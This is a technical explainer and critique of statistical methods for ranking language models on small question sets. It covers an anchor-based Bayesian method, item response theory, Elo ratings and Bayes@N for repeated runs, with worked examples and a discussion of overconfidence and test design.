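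Multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers to get an interval's likelihood assumes that the answers are independent given the interval. To calculate each interval's posterior probability with Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies its likelihood by its prior and divides by the sum of these products over all intervals.

Xiao and colleagues enter 1% instead of 0% for an anchor that never solves a question in its ten runs, and 99% instead of 100% for one that always does. Without this change, a single right answer on a question that two neighbouring anchors never solve would rule out the interval between them, regardless of the other answers. If every interval were ruled out this way, the last step would divide zero by zero. The 1% figure is a convention, and updating a flat prior on no successes in ten runs would instead give a mean of 8%.

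### A three-question example

If two anchors have overall success rates of 30% and 70%, the prior probabilities of the three intervals are 30%, 40% and 30%. The table lists the anchors' success rates on three questions and the averages the method derives from them.

| Question | Weaker anchor | Stronger anchor | Model below both | Model between | Model above both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 95% |
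| 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 30% | 75% |

Model C solves the first two questions and fails the third. The likelihoods are

- below both: 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.0285
- between: 0.75 × 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.236
- above both: 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.202

Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.0086, 0.0945 and 0.0606, which sum to 0.1636. Dividing each product by this sum gives posterior probabilities of about 5%, 58% and 37%.

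The evaluator finds the probability that C surpasses an anchor by adding the probabilities of the intervals above that anchor. After the test, the probability that C surpasses the weaker anchor rose from 70% to 95%. The probability that it surpasses the stronger anchor rose only from 30% to 37%, so three answers have done little to settle that comparison.

Model D fails the first question and solves the other two. The posterior probability is about 4% that it ranks below the weaker anchor, 56% that it ranks between the two anchors, and 40% that it ranks above the stronger one. It therefore surpasses the weaker anchor with probability 96%. Ordinary reporting would give both models 67%, but the anchor method puts D slightly ahead.

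These figures are approximate even if all the assumptions hold, because they average the chances on each question separately. θ_x is a single number, so a model near the top of an interval has better-than-average chances on every question at once. Averaging the product of the three chances across each interval accounts for this, and C's probabilities become 7%, 58% and 35%. With three questions, the shortcut changes the probabilities only slightly.

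### Why the harder question need not count for more

D has a small lead because it swapped a success on question 1 for a success on question 3, where the odds of success rise slightly faster from the middle interval to the top one. Question 3 being harder would not be enough by itself. The odds of solving question 3 are 30 to 70 in the middle interval and 75 to 25 in the top one, a sevenfold increase. On question 1, they go from 75 to 25 up to 95 to 5, a 6.3-fold increase. The swap therefore raises D's odds of being in the top interval instead of the middle one by a factor of 7/6.3, or about 1.1.

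The same reasoning shows that the original puzzle can't be answered from average solve rates alone, because the answer also depends on which models solve each question. Suppose half of all models are strong and half are weak, and A and B are each equally likely to be either. If strong models solve X 92% of the time and weak ones 88%, while strong models solve Y 35% of the time and weak ones 5%, the averages are 90% and 20%, as in the puzzle. The probability of being strong is then 42% for A and 82% for B. If the rates for strong and weak models are instead 98% and 82% on X, and 25% and 15% on Y, the averages are the same, but the probability of being strong is 51% for A and only 16% for B, because strong models almost never fail X.

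In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use an extreme version of this idea, without Bayes' rule. They run eight sizes of the Qwen3 model on each question and keep only the questions that every model below some size fails and every larger one solves. Each remaining question then provides a size threshold for placing a new model.

### Several runs per question

If the new model makes m runs at a question and succeeds c times, Xiao and colleagues replace the chance of a single answer by a binomial probability. For an anchor with success rate r, this is

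B(c; m, r) = C(m, c) × r^c × (1 − r)^(m − c)

where C(m, c) is again the number of ways to choose c runs out of m. The likelihood for an interval is the average of the two neighbouring anchors' values:

P(c successes | interval i) = [B(c; m, r_ij) + B(c; m, r_i+1,j)] / 2

With one run, this is the same as the earlier rule. With more runs, it amounts to assuming that the new model behaves exactly like one of the two anchors on each question, with both anchors equally likely.

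Suppose a model solves question 2 of the example in five of ten runs. The anchors' rates are 20% and 70%, so a rate near 50% suggests the middle interval. Under the published formula, though, this result is only 1.3 times as probable in the middle interval as in the top one. The factor would be 7 if the model's rate were equally likely to be anywhere between the anchors' rates, which is the reasoning behind the single-run rule.

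### A precursor in educational testing

*Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory* (Rudner, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to sort people into classes such as "master" and "non-master" of a skill. In one example, masters solve three questions with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, and non-masters with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. A candidate solves the first two and fails the third. The probability of this result is 0.19 for a master and 0.09 for a non-master. If 20% of candidates are masters, the posterior probability that this one is a master is 35%.

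Rudner obtained the success rates from a pilot group of people whose class was already known. Xiao and colleagues have no models known to lie inside each interval, so they estimate the interval's success rates from the anchors at its two ends. Like Xiao and colleagues, Rudner assumed that answers are independent, and pointed out that the method does not require abilities to follow a normal distribution. Xiao and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring their method to item response theory.

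### The Rasch model

Item response theory is the family of statistical models behind many standardised tests, such as the SAT. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives each test taker an ability a and each question a difficulty b:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher does so 73% of the time. Evaluators first estimate the questions' difficulties from the answers of many test takers, a step called calibration. They can then estimate a new test taker's ability using a few of the calibrated questions.

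Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch model to four fifths of the answers that 172 language models gave on 22 datasets. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the remaining fifth, the Rasch model gave the right answer the higher probability of being correct about 83% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from its estimates of question difficulty, and less from its estimates of the language models' ability.

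The Rasch model calls the Tencent puzzle a tie. Under its formula, the probability of a full set of answers is

e^(a × number right − total difficulty of the questions solved) / (product of 1 + e^(a − b) over all questions)

The ability a is multiplied only by the number of right answers, and the denominator is the same whichever questions the model solved. Two models with the same score on the same questions therefore get the same ability estimate, so A and B tie, as do C and D. When ability rises by one unit, the odds of success rise by the same factor on every question, so success on the harder question and failure on the easier one cancel.

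A two-parameter model breaks the tie by giving each question its own slope d, which multiplies (a − b) in the formula, so a success on a question with a steeper slope counts for more. Truong and colleagues found that adding slopes did not improve their predictions, probably because 172 models were too few to estimate them well. The anchor method is more flexible than the two-parameter model because it imposes no particular curve. If an anchor does worse on a question than the anchor two places below it, solving that question favours the lower of the two intervals between them.

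### Does item response theory need a bell curve?

Xiao and colleagues object that conventional item response theory assumes a Gaussian (normal) distribution of ability among test takers, which they consider reasonable for large groups of people but doubtful for a small number of language models. They are right that this assumption is common. Truong and colleagues write that analysts often choose a normal distribution for calibration, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) uses one too.

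Setting the average ability to zero is harmless. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose some zero point. The bell shape, however, is a real assumption. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2022), in *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling*, warn that it is difficult to check with right-or-wrong answers, and that some estimates can be badly wrong if the true distribution is highly skewed.

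But the Rasch model doesn't need this assumption. Take the test takers who solved exactly one of two questions. For any of them, the odds that it was question 1 are

e^(a − b₁) / e^(a − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁)

Ability cancels out when two questions are compared using only the models that solved exactly one of them. If nine models solved only X for every one that solved only Y, then Y is harder by about ln 9, or 2.2 units, whatever the models' abilities. Conditional maximum likelihood extends this idea to any number of questions by comparing test takers with the same total score. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) describes this method as one of the two usual solutions, the other being to assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, and applies it to a 13-question mathematics exam taken by 729 students.

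Conditional estimation works only when all questions have the same slope, and it has to leave out test takers who got everything right or everything wrong, as *Bayesian Prior Choice in IRT Estimation Using MCMC and Variational Bayes* explains. Another approach treats every ability and difficulty as an unknown number and fits them all together, as *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) does for models and whole benchmarks. This needs no distribution either, but it exaggerates the differences between questions on short tests. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh cite a proof that with two questions, the estimated difference approaches twice the true difference as more people take the test. By their approximate formula, the excess is about 5% with 20 questions.

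Once the questions' difficulties are known, a new model can be placed without assuming a distribution of ability. In *tinyBenchmarks*, one of the two papers that Xiao and colleagues cite for their objection, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) choose the ability that makes the new model's answers most probable. They used a statistical model with several kinds of ability, calibrated on earlier language models, and needed only 100 selected questions to estimate scores on the roughly 14,000-question MMLU benchmark with an average error of about 2%.

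Doing without a distribution is a drawback on very short tests, because if a model solves every question, its most probable ability is infinite. *ZPD Detector* (2026), which uses this procedure to help choose training data, stops its search 30 units beyond the easiest and hardest questions. The anchor method avoids the problem because it has a prior. In the three-question example, a model that solved everything would have an 82% probability of ranking above both anchors.

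That prior is also an assumption about the distribution of ability, although Xiao and colleagues present their method as free of such assumptions. It even resembles a normal curve. If all the questions were equally difficult, Rasch ability would be the log-odds of success plus a constant, and a flat prior on the success rate would become a logistic distribution on the ability scale, which is symmetrical and bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails.

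The objection is stronger when it comes to the number of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that calibration on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than calibration on large groups of people. Xiao and colleagues avoid needing a large group by testing a few anchors intensively. Testing six anchors ten times on each of 50 questions takes 3,000 runs, and the evaluator has to test the anchors again for any new set of questions.

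### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, invented for chess, rank models by head-to-head contests. Typically a person sees two models' answers to the same request and votes for the better one. If one model's rating is Δ points higher, its expected score, counting a tie as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. In the original system, the winner of each contest gains K × (1 − E) points, where E is the winner's expected score, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, sets K to 4, so a model gains two points for beating an equally rated model.

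These ratings depend on the order of the contests. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates every AI model's strength from all the votes at once. Bradley–Terry uses the same S-shaped curve as the Rasch model, but a second AI model takes the place of the question.

Rankings can also include assumptions about how ability is distributed. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) adds a small penalty on extreme strengths when fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which is equivalent to a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 1,200 Elo points. A prior that wide matters only for models with very few contests.

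Xiao and colleagues reject Elo ratings for this purpose because of the cost of collecting human votes on thousands of requests. Large leaderboards do use many votes, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) computes its ratings from 1,795,852 of them. But Elo ratings don't require human voters. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* allows a language model to judge, and questions with a known answer need no judge, because a model wins whenever it is right and its opponent is wrong. On the Tencent puzzle, A and B would have one win each.

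Small samples are a more serious obstacle than cost. If a new model wins 10 of 20 contests against a single opponent, the 95% Wilson interval for its expected score runs from 30% to 70%, which corresponds to a rating between about 150 Elo points below the opponent's and 150 above it.

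## What the ranking method showed with 50 questions and fewer

Xiao and colleagues used six OpenAI models as anchors: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3-mini-high and o1. They ran each anchor ten times on 50 questions. Success rates ranged from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for o1, with roughly even gaps. They then placed five openly available models among the anchors: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3-0324, QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-4-Maverick.

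Newer models have since superseded all eleven. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, GPT-4.5 was withdrawn from the API in July 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini are due to shut down on 23 October 2026. The last versions of GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model in their place. The results therefore matter as a test of the method, and applying it to new questions will require new anchors.

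### The 50 questions

The researchers started with 170 questions, 30 from each of five benchmarks (SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, MATH and ZebraLogic) and ten from each of two others (KOR-Bench and ProcBench). They accepted a question only if at least one, but no more than half, of a group of models from early 2025 had answered it correctly. They then cut the set to 50, keeping a variety of sources, tasks and anchor results, and reworded the questions to make it harder for models to recall answers from their training data.

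Of the final 50 questions, 30 test academic knowledge and reasoning, ten are mathematics problems, and ten ask the model to solve logic puzzles or follow a procedure. Only one of the 30 ZebraLogic puzzles remains. Many questions are multiple choice, with four to ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%, only a little below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 14%.

### Results from 50 questions down to five

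With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. The other four test models also fell clearly into one interval each. Xiao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 30, 20, 10 and 5 questions. DeepSeek-R1's most likely interval stayed the same down to 20 questions, although its probability fell. With 10 or fewer, no interval reached 50%, and the probability spread across neighbouring intervals.

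At 20 questions, the most likely interval for each of the other test models still had a probability of at least 65%. This is much higher than the prior, which would be about 14% for each inner interval if the anchors were evenly spaced. But it leaves up to a 35% chance that the model belongs in a different interval. If five placements were independent and each had a 65% probability of being right, all five would be right only 12% of the time.

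### Comparison with accuracy, pass@10 and the mean

Xiao and colleagues used the 20-question set to compare their method with three conventional reports. They applied the method once to a single run of each test model and once to ten runs of each.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen2.5-72B tied on single-run accuracy at 65%, or 13 right answers out of 20. The researchers cite this tie as a case where the Bayesian analysis reveals a difference that accuracy does not. Both scores are imprecise, since the 95% Wilson interval for 13 out of 20 is 43% to 82%.

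But Qwen2.5-72B is an awkward example. It was the only test model whose most likely interval differed between the single-run and ten-run analyses, so at least one analysis placed it wrongly. Its scores also varied most between runs. The tie may have come partly from a lucky run, and averaging ten runs would have reduced the effect of luck without any anchors.

The researchers are right that pass@10 is a poor way to rank these models. It raised every score and made the models harder to tell apart. On this measure, Llama-4-Maverick was level with DeepSeek-R1 and ten percentage points, or two of the 20 questions, ahead of QwQ-32B. Guessing also inflates pass@10. Twelve of the questions are multiple choice, five of them with only four options, and ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

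The third report gave the mean score over ten runs with the standard deviation. DeepSeek-V3-0324, QwQ-32B and Llama-4-Maverick all averaged close to 60%, with overlapping ranges. The anchor method still put Llama-4-Maverick one interval below the other two. Xiao and colleagues present this as evidence that their method is better at telling models apart.

However, the standard deviation is a weak baseline. It measures how much single runs vary, but the mean of ten runs is about 3.2 (√10) times as precise as a single run. For a model averaging 60% on these 20 questions, the standard deviation between runs could be as high as 11 points, but the standard error of the ten-run mean would be at most 3.5 points. Comparing two models question by question can be more precise still. The researchers didn't compare their method with either approach, so the experiment can't show how much the anchors added.

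### Do the finer distinctions hold up elsewhere?

The experiment had no ground truth to check the ranking against. Xiao and colleagues show that their method separates Llama-4-Maverick from QwQ-32B, but it may still have put them in the wrong order. Larger benchmarks offer a rough check, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives results for most of the same models. The percentages below come from three of the Tencent team's source benchmarks and two others. The DeepSeek-V3 in the table is an earlier version than the one Tencent tested, and o3-mini ran at medium instead of high reasoning effort.

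| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Redux | LiveBench | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.0 | 86.8 | 51.4 | 83.6 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 89.1 | 60.5 | 90.2 | 42.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 69.8 | 91.8 | 59.5 | 90.6 | 40.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.6 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 76.8 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 98.0 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 92.9 | 71.6 | 97.3 | 78.7 |
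| o1 | 78.0 | 92.8 | 75.7 | 96.4 | 81.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat Qwen2.5-72B on all five benchmarks, so Xiao and colleagues were probably right that the two models really differ despite their 65% tie. The order of Llama-4-Maverick and QwQ-32B depends on the subject. Llama-4-Maverick was slightly ahead on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, and QwQ-32B was far ahead on logic puzzles.

The benchmarks only partly support DeepSeek-R1's place between o3-mini-high and o1. It trailed o1 on three benchmarks and narrowly led on two. It also trailed o3-mini on three, even though o3-mini was using less reasoning effort than in the Tencent experiment.

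These results show that a different mixture of questions could reverse the order of some closely ranked models. They don't prove any placement wrong, because the Tencent ranking concerns success on its own mixture of 50 questions.

### What "robust" means here

Xiao and colleagues call the method robust because the most likely interval stayed the same when they reduced the test from 50 questions to 20. Robust here means stable, and a stable placement could still be wrong, for example if the questions favour one kind of model.

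Even as a test of stability, the experiment is limited, because the smaller sets were the first 30, 20, 10 and 5 questions on the list. The set of 50 includes the first 20 questions, so luck on those 20 affects both results. If the luck on different questions is independent, the error in a 20-question score has a correlation of √(20/50), or 0.63, with the error in the 50-question score. The two results would probably agree to some extent even if 20 questions were too few.

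The order of the list may also have helped, because the first 20 questions rotate through the sources and so are more balanced than many random draws would be. They include four questions each from SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and MATH, three from KOR-Bench and one from ProcBench.

The published result at this size uses one of about 47 trillion possible sets of 20 questions. The researchers could have drawn thousands of random sets from the answers they already had, with little extra work. This would have shown how often a model's placement depends on which questions are in the test.

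### Answers within an interval are not independent

In the earlier three-question example, averaging the anchors' rates on each question before multiplying changed the probabilities only slightly. The error can be large on longer tests, because the answers are independent given θ but not given only the interval it lies in.

Suppose two anchors have success rates of 20% and 80% on each of ten questions, and a new model gets nine right. Under the published rule, a model between the anchors has a 50% chance on every question. The probability of a particular sequence of nine right answers and one wrong one is then

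0.5⁹ × 0.5 = 0.00098

But a model between the anchors has a single θ, somewhere from 20% to 80%, that applies to all ten questions. If every value in that range is equally probable, the correct likelihood averages over θ after multiplying:

(1 / 0.6) × ∫ θ⁹(1 − θ) dθ ≈ 0.0049, with θ running from 0.2 to 0.8

The correct value is five times as large. Each right answer makes a high θ more probable, which makes the next right answer more probable. After nine right answers, a model in this interval has a 73% chance of getting the tenth right, but the published rule still uses 50%.

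The error makes the method overconfident. In this example, the published rule gives a 93% probability that the new model is better than the stronger anchor, while the correct calculation gives 68%. The overconfidence grows with more questions. The next table shows the same probability after a 20-question test with the same two anchors.

| Right answers out of 20 | Published rule | Correct calculation |
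|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42% | 23% |
| 16 | 87% | 41% |
| 17 | 98% | 63% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 19 | over 99.9% | 94% |

If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, then 17, 18, 19 and 20 right answers are equally common. Across these four results, the published rule gives an average probability of 99.5% that the new model beats the stronger anchor, but the new model would do so 85% of the time.

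The gap between 20% and 80% is unusually wide, and the error is smaller when the anchors are closer together. In one example, six anchors are evenly spaced from 14% to 82%, each anchor's success rate is the same on every question, and a new model gets 36 of 50 right. The published rule gives a 74% probability that the new model falls between the top two anchors, while the correct figure is about 65%. The error is more serious in the tail, where the published rule gives less than a 0.1% chance that the model is better than the top anchor and the correct chance is about 3%.

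Evaluators could easily fix the error by averaging the product over many small steps across each interval.

### How much one answer can count

Extreme success rates add to the overconfidence. The 1% and 99% that replace observed rates of 0% and 100% are an arbitrary choice, and they limit how much a single answer can count. If both anchors around one interval always solved a question and both anchors around another never did, a right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first interval by

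0.99 / 0.01 = 99

A wrong answer shifts the odds just as far the other way. The largest possible shift between neighbouring intervals, which share an anchor, is about 50-fold. One formatting mistake on a question that strong anchors always solve could therefore outweigh ten answers that each favoured the higher interval by a factor of 1.4.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the adjustment. It would be 999-fold with 0.1% and 99.9%, but only 11-fold with the flat-prior averages of 1/12 and 11/12.

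The effect compounds over ten runs of the new model. If both anchors around one interval never solved a question, both anchors around another always did, and the new model solves it in all ten runs, that question alone multiplies the odds in favor of the second interval by 99¹⁰, or about 90 quintillion. Allowing for the uncertainty in the anchors' rates would reduce the factor to about 185,000.

Xiao and colleagues found that ten runs gave sharper placements than one and considered this a strength of the method. Some of the sharpening is legitimate because more runs reduce prediction noise, but they can't reduce data noise.

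### Six anchors treated as exact

The method treats the anchors' success rates on each question as exact, although each rate comes from only ten runs. An anchor that solves a question in five of ten runs has a 95% Wilson interval from 24% to 76%. The overall success rates are more precise because they rest on 500 runs, but the likelihood uses the rates for each question. Two anchors that both have a true rate of 50% on a question will differ by 40 points or more in their ten runs about 12% of the time. The method would treat that chance difference as real evidence that the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

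Question selection can make this worse. The researchers kept questions partly because the anchors performed differently on them, and some of those differences would have been due to luck. If they used the same runs to select questions and to estimate success rates, the questions would appear to discriminate better than they do.

*Forty Questions* (2026), a study of identifying language models from their one-word answers, avoids this problem by choosing questions using half of each model's samples and scoring them on the other half. Ten selected questions, with two answers to each, identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 68% for ten random ones. But only four of the first ten questions were the same for both halves, and according to the study, the advantage is probably smaller for models outside the panel used for selection.

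Xiao and colleagues screened questions with a group of early-2025 models that included Qwen models, and the Qwen team also made two of the five test models. The screening kept a question only if at least half the group failed it. If either Qwen test model was in that group, this rule would have lowered its score compared with models from other developers.

More runs would make the anchors' rates more precise but would not show how other models of equal overall ability perform on each question. All six anchors come from one company. A model from another developer might be better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and worse at history, so its pattern of answers could differ from every anchor's. The method would still place it somewhere on the anchors' single scale.

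### The researchers' own limitations

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs good questions and representative anchors, and that new kinds of model may disrupt the ranking of the anchors.

Related methods have this problem when new models are stronger than old ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested eleven ways to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from at most 50 of its questions. They didn't test the Tencent method, but most of the eleven also rely on earlier models' results. When old and new models came from the same mixture, a model's average score on 50 random questions differed from its full score by 4.8 percentage points on average. A regression based on the earlier models' results reduced this error to 2.9 points.

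Zhang and colleagues then used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%. The regression missed by 13.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average. One of the methods that Maia Polo and colleagues had proposed for small tests missed by 4.7 points, losing its earlier advantage. The only method that still beat the plain average starts from that average and uses the earlier models only to correct it.

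The Tencent method could rank a model much stronger than o1 above o1, but it couldn't show by how much, because the only anchor above o1 is the artificial one that solves every question. Two such models would share the top interval.

The second limitation is that the method assumes questions are independent. The researchers consider this valid for a well-curated set but doubtful for questions with related meanings. Questions 12 and 23 on their own list clearly violate the assumption, since both ask, with the words in a different order, for the three theories about the origin of the Proto-Malay language in the same encyclopedia. A model that answers both correctly gets credit twice for the same fact. If one right answer multiplies the odds for an interval by five, the pair multiplies them by 25, although the second answer adds almost no information.

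The third limitation is that right-or-wrong marking does not suit open-ended questions in the humanities, and it also causes trouble with some multiple-choice questions. For a question about what kind of connection between neurons produces "after-discharge" in a reflex, the only answer marked correct is "ring", although "loop" and "circular" are also options. Another question is about what colour of light a dye absorbs if it emits light with an energy of 2.34 electronvolts, which is green. The answer key has red, but a dye normally has to absorb light of higher energy than it emits, and red light has less energy than green.

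The anchors were scored against the same answer key, so such questions do not automatically favour or penalise a new model. They can still distinguish between models, but they measure agreement with the key, so a model with a better grasp of physics might do worse.

### What a calibration test would look like

Xiao and colleagues write that their method delivers "statistically calibrated rankings" with about 20 questions. Rankings are calibrated if placements given a 65% probability are right about 65% of the time. The experiment did not check this, and five test models would be too few to do so. Even if all five placements were known to be right, the data would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 55%.

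Simulation is one way to check this, as it is for the coverage of error bars. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for repeated runs, includes such a test on synthetic data with known true values. A simulation of the Tencent method would quickly have revealed the overconfidence in the 20-question example.

Simulated answers follow whatever pattern the analyst assumes, so a full test also needs real models:

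1. Collect the answers of many models to a large pool of questions, and treat each model's success rate on the whole pool as the truth.
2. Choose a few older models as anchors and use the rest as test models, including some that are stronger than every anchor.
3. Select questions using only the anchors' answers, and estimate the anchors' success rates from separate runs.
4. Draw many random sets of 20 questions and calculate each test model's interval probabilities for every set.
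5. Group the placements by their stated probability and count how many were right.

The data for much of this already exist. Zhang and colleagues collected results for at least 84 models on every question of 19 benchmarks, and repeated each experiment 100 times with new random draws. The number of models matters more than the number of draws because different question sets given to the same model are not independent tests. With 100 test models, the measured hit rate for placements at 65% would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

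The test should also include a simpler method that ignores which questions the model solved. It would update a flat prior on the model's success rate with the number of right answers, then divide the resulting Beta posterior into intervals at the anchors' overall success rates. With six evenly spaced anchors, 13 right answers out of 20 would give the most likely interval a probability of just under 50%. The Tencent method gave at least 65% at this test size. The additional confidence could come from useful information about individual questions, from the faulty multiplication, or from both. If the simpler method's probabilities proved as accurate, evaluators could avoid running every anchor ten times on every question.

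## Repeated runs on thirty competition mathematics problems

The Tencent method gets more information from a short test by using other models' results. An evaluator can also run the new model many times on each question. Hariri, Samandar, Hinczewski and Chaudhary, of Case Western Reserve University, studied this approach after one of their own rankings proved unstable. The project page for *Don't Pass@k* describes how they ran 11 models eight times on a mathematics test and ranked them. The ranking changed after a ninth run and had changed again by the sixteenth.

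Their method is called Bayes@N, where N is the number of runs per question. *Don't Pass@k*, their paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, tests it on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025.

### From counts to a score

The evaluator sorts every run into one of C + 1 outcome categories, such as wrong, partly right and right, and gives each category k a weight w_k. Let π_jk be the unknown probability that the model's answer to question j falls in category k. The quantity to estimate is the weighted average over the M questions:

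θ = (1/M) × Σ_j Σ_k w_k π_jk

With just two categories, wrong and right, weighted 0 and 1, θ is the model's average success rate on these M questions.

Each question gets its own flat Dirichlet prior, like the one for F1 scores. If n_jk of the N runs at question j fall in category k, the posterior mean of π_jk is

q_jk = (1 + n_jk) / (N + C + 1)

and the posterior mean μ and variance σ² of θ are

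μ = (1/M) × Σ_j Σ_k w_k q_jk

σ² = Σ_j [Σ_k w_k² q_jk − (Σ_k w_k q_jk)²] / (M² (N + C + 2))

Both formulas are exact for any number of questions and runs, and a computer evaluates them instantly. The interval is approximate because the team's free software, scorio, calculates it as μ plus or minus 1.96σ, which assumes that the posterior is close to a bell curve.

An example in the software's documentation has two questions with five runs each. On each question, one answer is wrong (weight 0), two are partly right (weight ½) and two are right (weight 1). Each posterior is Dirichlet(2, 3, 3), so μ is (½ × 3 + 1 × 3)/8, or 56%, and σ is 9 percentage points. The plain weighted average of the marks is 60%.

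The team tried twelve schemes whose categories reflected formatting, answer length or the model's confidence as well as correctness. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 came first under every scheme they compared, but some models in the middle changed places. For example, two schemes that included confidence moved gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort above OpenThinker2-32B.

### The same ranking as average accuracy

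For right-or-wrong marks, the posterior mean simplifies to

μ = (1 + N × a) / (N + 2)

where a is the model's average accuracy over all its runs. If every model has the same number of runs, the formula multiplies each accuracy by the same positive number and adds the same constant. The model with the higher accuracy therefore always has the higher μ. The team proves the same result for weighted categories.

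Replacing average accuracy with Bayes@N and a flat prior never changes a ranking. The benefit is that Bayes@N also gives a standard deviation, σ, which shows how far to trust the differences between scores. Multiplying σ by (N + 2)/N converts it to a standard deviation for average accuracy.

σ mostly reflects variation between runs when each question has many runs, but with one run per question it reflects only the prior. This is because every question then has a posterior mean of either 1/3 or 2/3, and both give the same variance. On 30 questions, σ is 4.3 points whether the model solved all of them or none.

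### When to declare a winner

To compare models A and B, the evaluator calculates

z = |μ_A − μ_B| / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

The area under the standard bell curve to the left of z is the posterior probability that the model with the higher μ really is better on these questions. The probability is 95% when z is 1.645 and 97.5% when z is 1.96.

The team also gives a simpler rule of declaring no winner while the two models' credible intervals overlap. It presents the two rules as alternatives, but the second is much stricter. If both models have the same σ, their 95% intervals separate only when z reaches 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7%.

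To test the z-score, the team simulated 11 models with known success rates. Each model was a set of 30 weighted coins, one per question, and the models' true average success rates ranged from 23% to 73%. The second- and third-best models averaged 62.13% and 60.8%. In one simulated test with 80 runs per question, Bayes@N ranked these two in the wrong order, but over many such simulations it ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time.

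Reaching a z-score of 1.645 took about 199 runs per question, and reaching 1.96 took about 285. The models were then ranked correctly in 94.7% and 96.9% of simulations, respectively, so the stated probabilities were accurate for this pair. Detecting this 1.3-point gap takes a lot of computation. Testing two models 199 times on each of 30 questions requires 11,940 runs, or about 460 hours of GPU time at the average speed of the team's real experiments. Because z grows with the square root of the number of runs, continuing until the 95% intervals no longer overlap would take roughly 560 runs per question.

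Real models show noise of a similar size. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of a training method, reports testing fixed models on AIME 2024 three times, with 32 runs per question each time. The scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the study treats gaps of a point or less as noise.

The Case Western team works down a ranking of models and gives two neighbours the same rank if their z-score is below 1.645. With 80 runs per question, this rule sorted 20 model configurations into 11 ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other two contests. Shared ranks can mislead because the rule compares only neighbours. On AIME 2025, the models in places 7 to 11 all share a rank because each is close to the next, but the model in 7th place could still be clearly better than the one in 11th.

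### How many runs until the order settles

The real experiments covered 17 openly available models and the three reasoning-effort settings of gpt-oss-20b. Each of these 20 configurations attempted each of the 120 questions 80 times, for a total of 192,000 runs and 7,445 GPU-hours.

The team used the ranking after all 80 runs as the reference. It then measured how many runs a method needs before its ranking matches the reference exactly and continues to match as more runs are added. It averaged this number over 100,000 resamples drawn from the 80 runs. The main comparison used 11 configurations.

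| Contest | Bayes@N, mean runs | Best pass@k, mean runs |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |

On AIME 2024, Bayes@N converged within 80 runs, while the pass@k measures often failed to. On AIME 2025, even Bayes@N did not converge reliably. The paper's main text and project page both report this, although one figure caption lists Bayes@N as converging.

These averages depend heavily on which models are in the list. Across fifty groups of five models, the mean number of runs needed on HMMT ranged from 1.6 to 47.4. With groups of 15, it ranged from 55.6 to 76.5. With all 20 configurations, every contest had some resamples in which the order never settled.

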